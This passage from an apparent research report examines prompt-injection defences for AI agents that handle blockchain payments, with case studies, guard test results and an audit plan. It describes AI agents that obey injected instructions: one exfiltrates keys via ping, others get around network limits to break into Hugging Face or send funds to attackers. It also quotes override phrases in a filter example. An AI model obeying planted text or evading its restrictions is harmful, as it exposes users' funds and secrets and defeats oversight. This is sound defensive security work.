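It applies them to eleven real attacks on AI products, all of which leaked information. In one, a hidden instruction made the coding agent Claude Code read secret keys and send them out in a network request made by ping, a command for testing connections. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had exempted ping.

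The paper also addresses the objection that a capable agent will break out of its restrictions. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents used a shared software-download service to get around network limits during internal tests, then broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The paper attributes this to how OpenAI built the restrictions, which let the download service make unchecked requests. That diagnosis is fair, but the incident also shows how easily a skilled team can leave a gap. The case studies examine known attacks, so they can't show how many new ones the principles would stop.

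Writing the rules is still an unsolved problem, according to the paper. Precise rules need a fixed list of possible actions, but a general assistant can do almost anything, and its users state their wishes loosely. Smart contracts have an advantage here because the escrow can only pay, refund or wait. But the most important rule, that the guide must be good enough, is as hard to write in code as the paper's example, "do not share sensitive data".

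### Fixed answers, fixed recipients and caps

A contract can reject any output except "yes" or "no", so that a manipulated model can't change the recipient, the amount or later prompts. An attacker can still choose which of the two answers the model gives. Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence called Data Sentinel with text telling the model to sort messages into "Spam" and "Normal" when its real task was to classify their sentiment. The model still output a single label, but it did the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy.

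An allowlist restricts who can receive money. *NOMOS* (2026) shows one working in a simulated bank. A user asked an agent to pay a bill that contained an instruction to send money to another account. The agent obeyed and requested a 50-dollar transfer, but a rule outside the model blocked it because the user had never named or paid that recipient. In another attack in the same paper, the agent tried to send zero dollars with the user's private data in the subject line. A spending cap would allow that transfer, so the rules have to cover every field of a payment.

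Caps limit the size of a loss, but an attacker can get around a cap on single payments by asking for many small ones, so the contract or wallet also needs a cap on the total, for example per day. Code on the blockchain can enforce all these rules, and they are permanent if nobody can upgrade the contract. Bankr's team, by contrast, lost its block on Grok's replies during a rewrite.

### Delays and human approval

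A delay between the decision and the payment gives people time to object, but it works only if someone checks the decision. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) studied attacks on tool-using agents that stay hidden from the user. Its most successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash worked in 50.3 percent of attempts, and in 42.4 percent the user would not have noticed. Warnings in the prompt did not consistently reduce the number of successful attacks, and did not make the remaining ones easier to notice.

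The escrow's client has an advantage over those users because the client can read the guide, and needs no technical skill to object if it is 300 careless words. The owner of a trading agent that makes hundreds of payments a day is in a much weaker position.

Requiring a person to approve every payment is a stronger defence than giving them a right to object, because no payment is made if they don't respond. GenLayer recommends human review for critical decisions. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that people may approve requests they don't understand, and someone who sees fifty similar requests a day will probably stop reading them. Ordinary code should generate the request and show the recipient and amount, because a fooled agent could write a misleading summary.

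### Lending an agent part of a wallet

Wallet agents need a way to spend without controlling the whole account. In a Fortune opinion piece, *Crypto users keep getting robbed because of a simple design flaw*, William Mougayar (2026) compares a crypto wallet to a vault that its owner carries around and opens at every shop. He proposes a separate spending wallet with a limit, a list of permitted destinations and a time window for each session.

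Two Ethereum standards help with this. EIP-7702, part of a 2025 upgrade, lets an ordinary account use the code of a smart contract, so the account can follow programmed rules. According to OpenZeppelin's *EOA Delegation*, an owner can then create extra keys with limited permissions. But the original key keeps full control and can bypass every rule, so an owner who gives it to the agent gets no protection from EIP-7702.

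ERC-7710 describes how one account can delegate specific powers to another. The owner signs a delegation, which might let an agent spend up to 1,000 dollars in USDC before Friday. To use it, the agent sends the delegation and its proposed payment to a contract called a delegation manager. The manager checks that the delegation covers the payment and then has the owner's account make it. MetaMask's *Delegation* describes a working version with add-on rules called caveat enforcers. Dynamic, a wallet company, documents a setup in which a user's wallet delegates a capped amount of a token to an agent's wallet.

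*ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024) leaves the limits on a delegation to each manager. It warns that a manager could misread a delegation's terms, and recommends thorough audits. The standard is still a draft, and its security section ends with "Needs discussion". These pages describe features and report no tests against attackers.

### When a safe transaction turns harmful

A transaction guard checks a payment before the wallet signs it, but the network may not carry out the payment until several seconds later, and other people can change the state of the blockchain in the meantime. Suppose a wallet agent wants to trade 10,000 dollars in USDC for ether on an automated exchange, and a simulation shows that it will receive ether worth 9,900 dollars. An attacker sees the pending trade, buys ether first to push up the price, and sells it right after the agent's trade goes through.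 This is called a sandwich attack, and it leaves the agent with only 9,500 dollars' worth of ether. The guard's simulation was correct when it ran, but it ran before the attacker changed the price.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) calls this problem state drift and presents a guard against it. The guard holds the signing key, so the agent can only propose transactions. The guard first runs each proposal on a private copy of the blockchain and records what would happen to the wallet's balances, spending permissions and property. It refuses a proposal outright if, for example, money would go to a person's account that is not on the allowlist.

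Next, a solver looks for a price at which the trade would break the owner's policy. A solver is a program that either finds an example meeting a set of conditions or proves that none exists. The policy in the tests allowed a loss of up to 3 percent of the money going out plus 25 dollars, up to a total of 5,000 dollars per session. Prices could differ from the guard's own figures by up to 0.5 percent. In the worst case for the trade above, the USDC is worth 10,050 dollars and the ether 9,850.50, a loss of 199.50. The limit is 0.03 × 10,050 + 25 = 326.50 dollars, so the trade passes.

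The guard then turns the result into conditions for the wallet to enforce. It allows the incoming amount to fall by up to 1 percent, so the wallet must receive ether worth at least 9,801 dollars by the guard's figures. The solver checks that this minimum also satisfies the policy. The worst-case loss is 10,050 − 0.995 × 9,801, or about 298 dollars, which is still under the limit. The wallet is a smart contract that makes the trade and checks the conditions in a single transaction. If the sandwich attack leaves it with only 9,500 dollars' worth of ether, the wallet cancels the trade and keeps its USDC.

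### How Proof-Gated Signing performed

Ghosh ran scripted tests of the guard on a simulated blockchain, using 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of harmless activity, with ten versions of each. For attacks that required fooling the agent, Ghosh assumed that the attacker had already done so.

| Attack | Result with Proof-Gated Signing |
|---|---|
| Payment to the attacker, to a look-alike address, or hidden inside a trade | Guard refused all 30 |
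| Fake giveaway that gains permission to spend, or a leftover permission used later | Guard refused all 20 |
| Fake exchange, or a fake bridge to another blockchain | Guard refused all 20 |
| Transfer of the wallet's vault to the attacker | Guard refused all 10 |
| Sandwich attack, exchange code replaced, or token fee raised after the check | Wallet cancelled all 30 |
| Payment in a token whose owner raises the fee after the check | Wallet cancelled all 10 |
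| Sandwich attack by someone who can read the wallet's conditions | All 10 trades went through, attacker gained nothing |
| 20 to 30 trades that each lose a little | Guard stopped 1 of 10, and capped the losses in the other 9 |

In the last kind of attack, each trade lost about 1.8 percent, a loss the policy allowed. The session limit held the attacker's gain to between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard. An attacker could start again in a new session.

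Ghosh ran the same scenarios with simpler guards.

| Guard | Attacks prevented | Harmless scenarios passed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and solver only | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

In 50 of the attack scenarios, something changed after the check. Simulation alone missed all 50, and the allowlist missed 40. The allowlist did fairly well overall because most of the attacks used contracts that weren't on it, but it also blocked some legitimate contracts that weren't listed.

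Ghosh also had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, review the transactions in 120 of the scenarios. It stopped 58.3 percent of the attacks, while Proof-Gated Signing stopped 93.3 percent on the same set. The model recognised that a large trade with no minimum price was open to a sandwich attack, but it approved every deposit into the fake bridge, which looked just like a real one. Showing the model the simulation raised its approval of harmless transactions from 85 to 98 percent. However, the model then approved all five attacks in which the attacker replaced an exchange's code after the check, up from two, because the simulation showed no problem.

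Proof-Gated Signing wrongly refused 3 of the 120 harmless scenarios. All three were trades of $100,000 or more whose expected costs of 2.2 to 2.6 percent were within the 3 percent limit, but whose worst-case costs exceeded it. Longer use caused more refusals. In five sessions of 40 ordinary transactions each, Proof-Gated Signing blocked 17 of the 200 transactions. Four of these would have failed anyway. Of the other 13, nine were refused because normal trading costs had used up the session limit.

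Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks used to test it, so the figures don't predict how the guard would perform on a public blockchain. An audit of an early version found a flaw that Ghosh had missed. The guard counted the amount the agent meant to pay, even if a token's fee diverted part of it before it reached the recipient. Without the check that Ghosh then added, all ten attacks of that kind succeeded. The guard also doesn't cover permissions that an agent signs outside a transaction, and it blocks genuine bridges as well as fake ones unless the owner adds a rule for the genuine ones.

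### Twenty runs with live models

In the scripted tests, Ghosh assumed the agent had already been fooled, so Ghosh also let two real models operate the wallet. Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude model, Haiku, each attempted ten tasks, six of which contained an injection. Ghosh truthfully told the models that they were on a test blockchain, which may have made them more careful than they would be with real money.

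Both models ignored a false invoice and an advert for a fake exchange. Opus also rejected a fake giveaway and a request to hand over the vault. Haiku reported trying to comply with both, but a safety filter in the software running it stopped it before any proposal reached the guard. After reading about a fake bridge in what looked like ordinary documentation, both models proposed a deposit into it, which the guard blocked. Twenty runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that a guard is most useful against fakes that a capable model can't distinguish from the real thing.

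### The escrow, hardened

The escrow can use several of these limits at once. Each comment in the sketch below names the attack that the line limits.

```
 1 setup: both parties sign brief, prompt,
          payee, arbiter and deadline      # altered or hidden terms
 2 balance = 1,000; result = "no"          # loss of other funds
 3 submit(text): require sender == payee   # submissions by strangers
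 4   require result == "no", no dispute,
             now < deadline, attempts < 3  # endless retries
 5   attempts = attempts + 1               # endless retries
 6   require plain text, 1,500+ words      # invisible text, short work
 7   answer = judge(prompt, brief, text)   # no tools or keys to steal
 8   if answer is not "yes" or "no":
       send case to arbiter                # client jams the model
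 9   else: result = answer
10   final_at = now + 3 days               # payment before anyone looks
11 dispute(bond): require now < final_at
     send case to arbiter                  # injected yes or no
12 settle: require no open case and
           now >= final_at                 # payment during a dispute
13   if result == "yes": pay payee once    # changed recipient, double pay
14   else if now > deadline: refund client # money stuck for ever
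```

On GenLayer, every line except line 7 would run in deterministic mode. With an AI oracle or a wallet agent, line 7 would wait for a signed answer, and the other lines would limit the damage from a stolen signing key or a fooled model.

Plain text in lines 1 and 6 lets both parties read every sentence the model reads, which a link can't guarantee. The limit on attempts applies per escrow, so the freelancer can't get around it by opening new accounts. At the 2 percent chance per attempt assumed earlier, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 percent, compared with 64 percent for fifty attempts. If the client also catches nine out of ten false approvals within the three days, the chance of an undeserved payment falls to about 0.6 percent.

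The arbiter in lines 8 and 11 is a person or service that both parties chose at the start. The arbiter can be bribed or lose a key, so the hardened escrow has one more credential to protect. The loser of a dispute forfeits the bond, which discourages a client from objecting to everything.

None of the rules can check whether the guide deserves payment. A freelancer who pads 300 careless words to 1,500 and adds a sentence that fools the judge will meet all of them, provided the client doesn't object in time. The correct amount goes to the correct recipient, and the judge's answer is on the list of allowed answers. Proof-Gated Signing would also approve the transfer, because its policy treats money sent to an approved recipient as a legitimate payment.

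### The price in time, fees and autonomy

Checks written in ordinary code are fast and cheap to run. Ghosh measured a typical delay of 0.16 seconds per check, and the guard increased gas use by about 41,000 units, or 46 percent, compared with the same transactions without it. At an ether price of 2,500 dollars, the extra gas costs between 10 cents and 3 dollars on Ethereum, depending on how busy the network is.

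Asking several models costs more than asking one. GenLayer estimates that fees need to be 60 to 100 times the cost of running the models, because otherwise validators would save money by accepting the leader's answer without checking it. If the models cost one cent to run, the fee would be 60 cents to a dollar, which is small for a 1,000-dollar escrow but too much for a two-dollar task. Appeals can enlarge the group from five validators to as many as 1,000, which would presumably raise fees.

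The dispute window makes an honest freelancer wait three days for payment. Human review is a bigger burden, because the client must read every guide carefully, which the model was supposed to do. Suppose a review takes five dollars' worth of someone's time, and an unreviewed escrow pays out wrongly 5.9 percent of the time. If review catches every bad guide, it is worth its cost for payments above about 85 dollars (5 / 0.059). For smaller payments, the client would lose less on average by relying on the model alone.

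## What security audits and published guidance cover

Developers usually pay a security firm to audit a contract like the hardened escrow before it holds real money. The firm searches a fixed version of the code for mistakes. The public audits of AI-related blockchain projects mostly cover contracts and cryptography, and none clearly covers the model or the text it reads.

### What an auditor looks at

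The client and the firm first agree which files to review and record their exact version, usually as a commit hash, which identifies one saved version of the code. Least Authority, for example, lists the code folders it reviewed for Ethrex, software for running a network on top of Ethereum. Engineers then read the code, run software that looks for known kinds of mistakes, and test the contract with random inputs. They grade each problem by severity, and the client fixes what it can. Halborn (2024) gave one engineer a week and four days to review Genius's contracts and reported ten issues, none rated critical or high.

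Auditors don't promise to find everything. Zealynx, another audit firm, describes a review as "a limited effort in terms of time, resources, and expertise". One of its audits covered the main contract and six supporting libraries of a vault for leveraged bets on Polymarket. If Polymarket settled a question wrongly, as it did with the Ukrainian minerals deal, the vault's users could lose money even if the auditors had found every bug.

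An audit of the escrow would have the same gap. The auditor would confirm that only the freelancer can submit work, that the contract pays once, and that the client can't collect a refund early. To test the payment, the auditor would replace the model with a stand-in that always returns yes, and check that $1,000 reaches the freelancer. These tests could pass even if the real model approves 300 careless words, because the contract is supposed to pay whenever the model returns yes.

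On GenLayer, the prompt is part of the contract's code, so an auditor will read it. But reading the prompt doesn't show how a model will respond to a hostile web page, and each validator's operator can switch models after the audit. On Delphi, creators write a new prompt for every market, so an audit of the contracts can't cover prompts written later.

### One week on a Gensyn vault

*Gensyn Buyback-and-Burn Vault* (2026), one of the security firm Trail of Bits' reviews for Gensyn, covers a week's work in April on a contract that buys back tokens and destroys them. The firm found three low-severity issues and one informational issue.

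The first concerned the limit on how much the vault can trade in each period. The vault counted ether separately from WETH, which is a token form of ether with the same value. With a limit of 100 ether, it could trade 100 in each form, or 200 in total.

The second and third issues concerned the vault's approved trading routes. Changing the token the vault buys invalidated every approved route without warning and left the old routes in storage. The vault also didn't check that the trading pools on a route came from the official contract of Uniswap, a large automated exchange, so a route could include a fake pool.

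The last issue was in the developers' own invariant tests, which run random sequences of actions and check that certain rules still hold. An attempt to reduce a counter below zero in the test code left buybacks, the vault's main function, without effective test coverage.

Gensyn could fix all four issues without learning whether a planted web page would mislead Delphi's AI judge. The vault doesn't appear to use a model, so the auditors had no apparent reason to test this. Two of the findings are still useful for AI-powered contracts. A wallet agent's spending cap can have the same flaw if it counts equivalent assets separately. A model test can also report that no attack succeeded only because every run crashed before the hostile prompt reached the model.

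### Public audits of AI projects

Trail of Bits' *Gensyn Delphi Dynamic Paramutuel Markets* (2026) comes closer to covering an AI oracle. The firm spent 3.4 weeks on the contracts that run Delphi's markets, and its entry for the review lists no findings. Gensyn says the auditors went line by line through the pricing formula, the stages of a market's life, the contract that creates markets and the interfaces between contracts. Gensyn describes the AI judge and its prompts separately and doesn't mention an audit of them.

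Gensyn also says the auditing took months and involved several rounds. Trail of Bits' catalogue lists only one Delphi review before the launch, but the 3.4 weeks of work may have been spread over a longer period, or the firm may not have published earlier rounds.

Trail of Bits' *Numerai* (2019), an older review, appears beside a list of related audits that includes two for Gensyn from September 2026. One covers "Delphi LMSR Markets with Automated Settlement". LMSR is a formula for pricing bets, and automated settlement is the part of Delphi where a model's answer reaches the contract. This audit is therefore the most likely to have covered some of the systems around the model, but the list doesn't give its scope or findings.

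The table combines these entries with others from Trail of Bits' public catalogue. EZKL is software that makes zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output. Automata is one of the projects on which researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack on enclaves.

| Project and subject | Date | Time spent | Does the model layer appear to be in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gensyn, token | September 2025 | 0.2 weeks | No |
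| Gensyn, bridged token | April 2026 | 0.2 weeks | No |
| Gensyn, buyback vault | April 2026 | 1 week | No, all four findings concern contract code or its tests |
| Gensyn, Delphi markets | April 2026 | 3.4 weeks | Not by Gensyn's account |
| Gensyn, token minting cap | September 2026 | Not given | Unlikely |
| Gensyn, Delphi markets with automated settlement | September 2026 | Not given | Possibly in part |
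| AiLayer 6079, contracts | May 2024 | 3 weeks | Unlikely |
| Automata | February 2025 | 8 weeks | Unclear, listed as a blockchain audit |
| EZKL | March 2025 | 11 weeks | Proofs about models, listed as a cryptography audit |

The EZKL audit covers verifiable inference, which can't detect a planted instruction. Automata's audit took place before researchers published TEE.fail, so its age matters as well as its scope.

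Web searches found no audit reports on GenLayer's or Ritual's contracts or models. This is less surprising for GenLayer, whose roadmap puts the final security audits just before its mainnet. The Trail of Bits catalogue doesn't show either network, nor ORA or Phala, two other projects that connect AI to blockchains, but other firms may have audited any of them. OffSeq has published an automated scan of GenLayer's website, which scored 30 out of 100 for security headers and 60 for email security. These scores don't measure whether validators' models resist manipulation.

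Trail of Bits evidently knows how to attack AI models. Its catalogue includes a 2025 talk on testing AI systems for indirect prompt injection and a disclosure from the same year about injections that let an attacker run code through an AI agent. But there is no public sign that a blockchain client has hired the firm to attack the model that decides the client's payments.

### Scans, promises and bug reports

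Users may see "audited" applied to much weaker checks. Gensyn offers an installable skill that lets a wallet agent trade on Delphi. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *delphi* (2026) says the site "audited" the skill on 23 April, and gives it a pass and a risk level of "SAFE". The same page flags a prompt injection risk because the skill reads untrusted market descriptions. The rating and the warning can both be right if "SAFE" means only that the skill contains no malicious code.

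ClawHub's *Gensyn Delphi Skills*, another automated check, also found nothing wrong in the code, but more usefully recommends a separate wallet with limited funds and explicit confirmation before any trade. Gensyn screens market questions with a list of banned words and a language model. It presents this as a filter against abuse and gives no figures on how many injections the filter stops.

Gensyn's marketing claims more than its documentation does. The launch announcement, in AAP's *Gensyn Launches Delphi, the AI-Powered Information Market*, describes AI settlement as "removing the risk of human manipulation or bias", but Gensyn explains in its guide that verification wouldn't catch a creator who entered the wrong oil price.

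Gensyn's *Reporting a Vulnerability* is a policy for outsiders who want to report flaws. It covers the contracts, the website and the service that runs models for creators, and it ranks manipulation of a market's settlement as critical, like theft of users' funds. It doesn't mention prompt injection, although an injection that changes a settlement would seem to qualify. Services that Gensyn doesn't run are out of scope, which probably excludes the cloud companies' models.

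Gensyn's policy offers researchers public credit and mentions no payment. Gensyn promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules, but the rules forbid any interaction with other users' funds. A researcher who planted a false article to sway a live market would break this rule, because the result would move traders' money. Researchers who follow the rules can therefore test Delphi's judge only on the test network or in markets where they hold every stake.

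### Where the published advice agrees

The best-known general guidance comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of the ten most serious risks in various kinds of software. QuillAudits' *Auditing software when the software has a brain* (2026) summarises two of these lists. The list for AI agents ranks the hijacking of an agent's goals first, and also includes compromised third-party components and insecure messages between agents. The list for language models includes prompt injection and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power than its task needs. Both lists cover AI software in general, so a developer still has to work out what each risk means for a smart contract.

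The Security Alliance, a cryptocurrency security group, publishes more specific advice. Its guide *Prompt Injection Defenses*, by munamwasi, jubos and masterfung, tells developers to distrust any text that comes from a blockchain or a community proposal. QuillAudits gives the same warning about token names.

The audit firms agree on several other points, mostly about wallet agents. Quantstamp's *When AI Meets Blockchain* advises developers to assume that someone will eventually compromise the agent, to keep private keys out of its reach, and to put withdrawal limits or delays in a contract. Zealynx's *When LLMs Sign Transactions* recommends that the model propose payments and separate code approve them. It also warns that granting permission to spend can be more dangerous than making a payment, because no funds leave the wallet at first and the theft can come weeks later.

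Two academic surveys help a developer judge how much protection an agent needs. Romandini and colleagues divide agents into those that answer questions, those that carry out specific orders and those that pursue a goal over many steps. Algithami uses a similar scale with five levels, from agents that only read the blockchain to groups of agents that work together. An agent that only reads can mislead its owner, but it can't move money out of the wallet.

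### Disagreements, and a flawed example

The firms disagree about how much to rely on the model for security. Quantstamp starts its list of defences with careful prompts and checks on the model's input, whereas Zealynx argues that the prompt isn't a security boundary. The tests of adaptive attacks in the previous section support Zealynx's view. They also cast doubt on the advice in the Security Alliance's guide, which recommends six commercial products, including several injection detectors, but cites no tests of any of them.

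QuillAudits recommends a simple filter that rejects text containing certain phrases, such as "you are now" and "system:". A product guide might well include "you are now ready to pair the device" or "Operating system: Android", and the filter would reject both. But it would accept the freelancer's hidden claim that the work has already passed review.

Quantstamp suggests a second agent that watches the first and can veto its payments. This agent would take no prompts from users, but it would still have to read the proposed transactions, which can contain an attacker's text. Quantstamp also allows for a watcher that follows simple rules. In Ghosh's tests, rules stopped far more attacks than a language model reviewing the same transactions.

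Fixed rules can also fail if the developer applies them to the wrong numbers. QuillAudits publishes a short program that it says can't be prompt-injected. For each payment an agent proposes, the program checks whether the destination is on an allowlist, whether the total value stays under a cap, and whether the expected loss on a trade is too high.

Suppose a wallet agent holds 10,000 USDC, its cap is 1,000 dollars, and the USDC contract is on the allowlist. An attacker persuades the agent to propose sending all the USDC to a new address. In an ordinary Ethereum transaction, the destination field would contain the USDC contract's address, and the value field would be zero because it counts only ether. The real recipient and amount are in a separate data field that the program never reads. If the fields it does read have their usual Ethereum meaning, the program will approve the theft.

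The third check has another gap, because the program takes the expected loss from the agent's own proposal and treats a missing figure as zero. A fooled agent can therefore pass the check by leaving the figure out. Following Zealynx's advice would close both gaps, because it requires separate code to decode the exact transaction and simulate its effects.

QuillAudits also proposes recording with each payment a hash of everything the agent read, so that investigators can reconstruct the inputs. A hash can only confirm that a saved copy is genuine, so the owner must also store the text. A hash alone would not have recovered the missing Morse code post in the Bankr case. Algithami's survey proposes a related standard record of why a rule allowed or blocked a payment.

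### How much of the advice rests on evidence

The advice to put limits outside the model has the best support, from Ghosh's tests and the Freysa case. The router study and real thefts by malicious software support the advice to keep keys away from the model. That isn't always enough, since the ElizaOS agent in the false-memory experiment never saw its key and still sent the money. Romandini and colleagues note that ElizaOS can block transactions with a low trust score, but it bases that score on a token's performance and market conditions, which don't show whether the recipient is a thief.

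Other advice has weaker support. QuillAudits recommends enclaves but doesn't mention the cheap physical attacks on them. It says 26 routers inserted malicious commands, but the study found nine. It gives no source for its figures on the number of agents in use, such as 250,000 active each day.

All three audit firms sell the reviews they recommend, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the danger but doesn't make their advice wrong. Zealynx's article also includes an advert for a 500-dollar membership. QuillAudits admits that there is no established method for auditing AI agents and that clients who hire auditors for such projects typically get a review of the contracts alone, which is consistent with the public record.

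### An audit plan for the whole system

An audit of an AI-powered contract should include the usual code review and also test everything around the model. The ten checks below draw on the evidence in earlier sections. In these checks, "All" means validators, oracles and wallet agents.

| Check | Applies to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replace the model with a script that gives whatever answer the attacker wants, and measure the largest possible loss | All | Freysa's unchecked transfer; Ghosh's tests |
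| 2. Plant hostile text in every source the model reads, and revise it after each failure | All | Adaptive attacks beat most tested defences |
| 3. Submit bad and borderline work with no attack, to measure ordinary mistakes | All | Kota's oracle tests; Gudiño-Rosero's experiment |
| 4. Count how often one text fools several models at once | Validators, oracles with several models | Kota's correlated errors; no test on a live network |
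| 5. Rerun every old attack after a rewrite or a change of model | All | Bankr's lost safeguard |
| 6. Trace each credential through prompts, logs, routers and software packages | All | 17 routers where someone used a planted key |
| 7. Try to exceed each cap with equivalent assets, spending permissions and new sessions | Mostly wallet agents | Gensyn's double limit; Ghosh's session limit |
| 8. Try to give orders through dashboards and staff accounts | Oracles, wallet agents | The AIXBT theft |
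| 9. Change prices or contract code between the check and the payment | Wallet agents | Simulation alone missed all 50 such attacks |
| 10. Make the model fail or give no answer, and see who gains | All | Reasoning from GenLayer's sample code; no known incident |

If the contract handles private data, the auditor should also try to reconstruct that data from the published answers. Laboratory experiments and simple arithmetic support this check, but there is no known case of such reconstruction outside the laboratory.

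The first check costs the least to run because it needs no model. For the escrow, the script would answer yes to everything, name a new recipient, return an empty reply and request payment twice. At most, it should trigger one payment of 1,000 dollars to the freelancer after the three-day wait. The same test would have exposed the gaps in QuillAudits' sample program.

The eighth check can take the longest. Quantstamp mentions a six-month project for a client named Ground that examined the people, devices and suppliers involved in signing transactions and found about thirty ways an attacker could get in. That is much more work than a week on one vault. But Quantstamp also reports that cryptocurrency worth $742 million was lost in September 2026, mainly through attacks on the systems that approve transactions, which a code review would not necessarily cover.

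For the second check, the auditor has to decide how many attacks to try. By the same arithmetic as for a contract's clean record, an auditor who sees 3,000 independent attempts fail can be fairly confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 0.1 percent of the time. With five validators per attempt, this takes 15,000 model calls, which would cost 150 dollars at one cent each. On Delphi's reproducible path, each attempt must use a different text, because the same text always gives the same result. The figure is no guarantee, because a skilled attacker may think of something the auditor didn't.

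A report on the model layer should record the model's exact version, the prompt, the sources and the date, just as an ordinary audit records a commit hash. Delphi's receipts already contain the model and the prompt for markets on the reproducible path. A cloud provider may update a model without changing its name, and a GenLayer operator can switch models at any time, so auditors would have to repeat their tests regularly. Developers could automate much of that work by saving the auditor's attacks and rerunning them every week.
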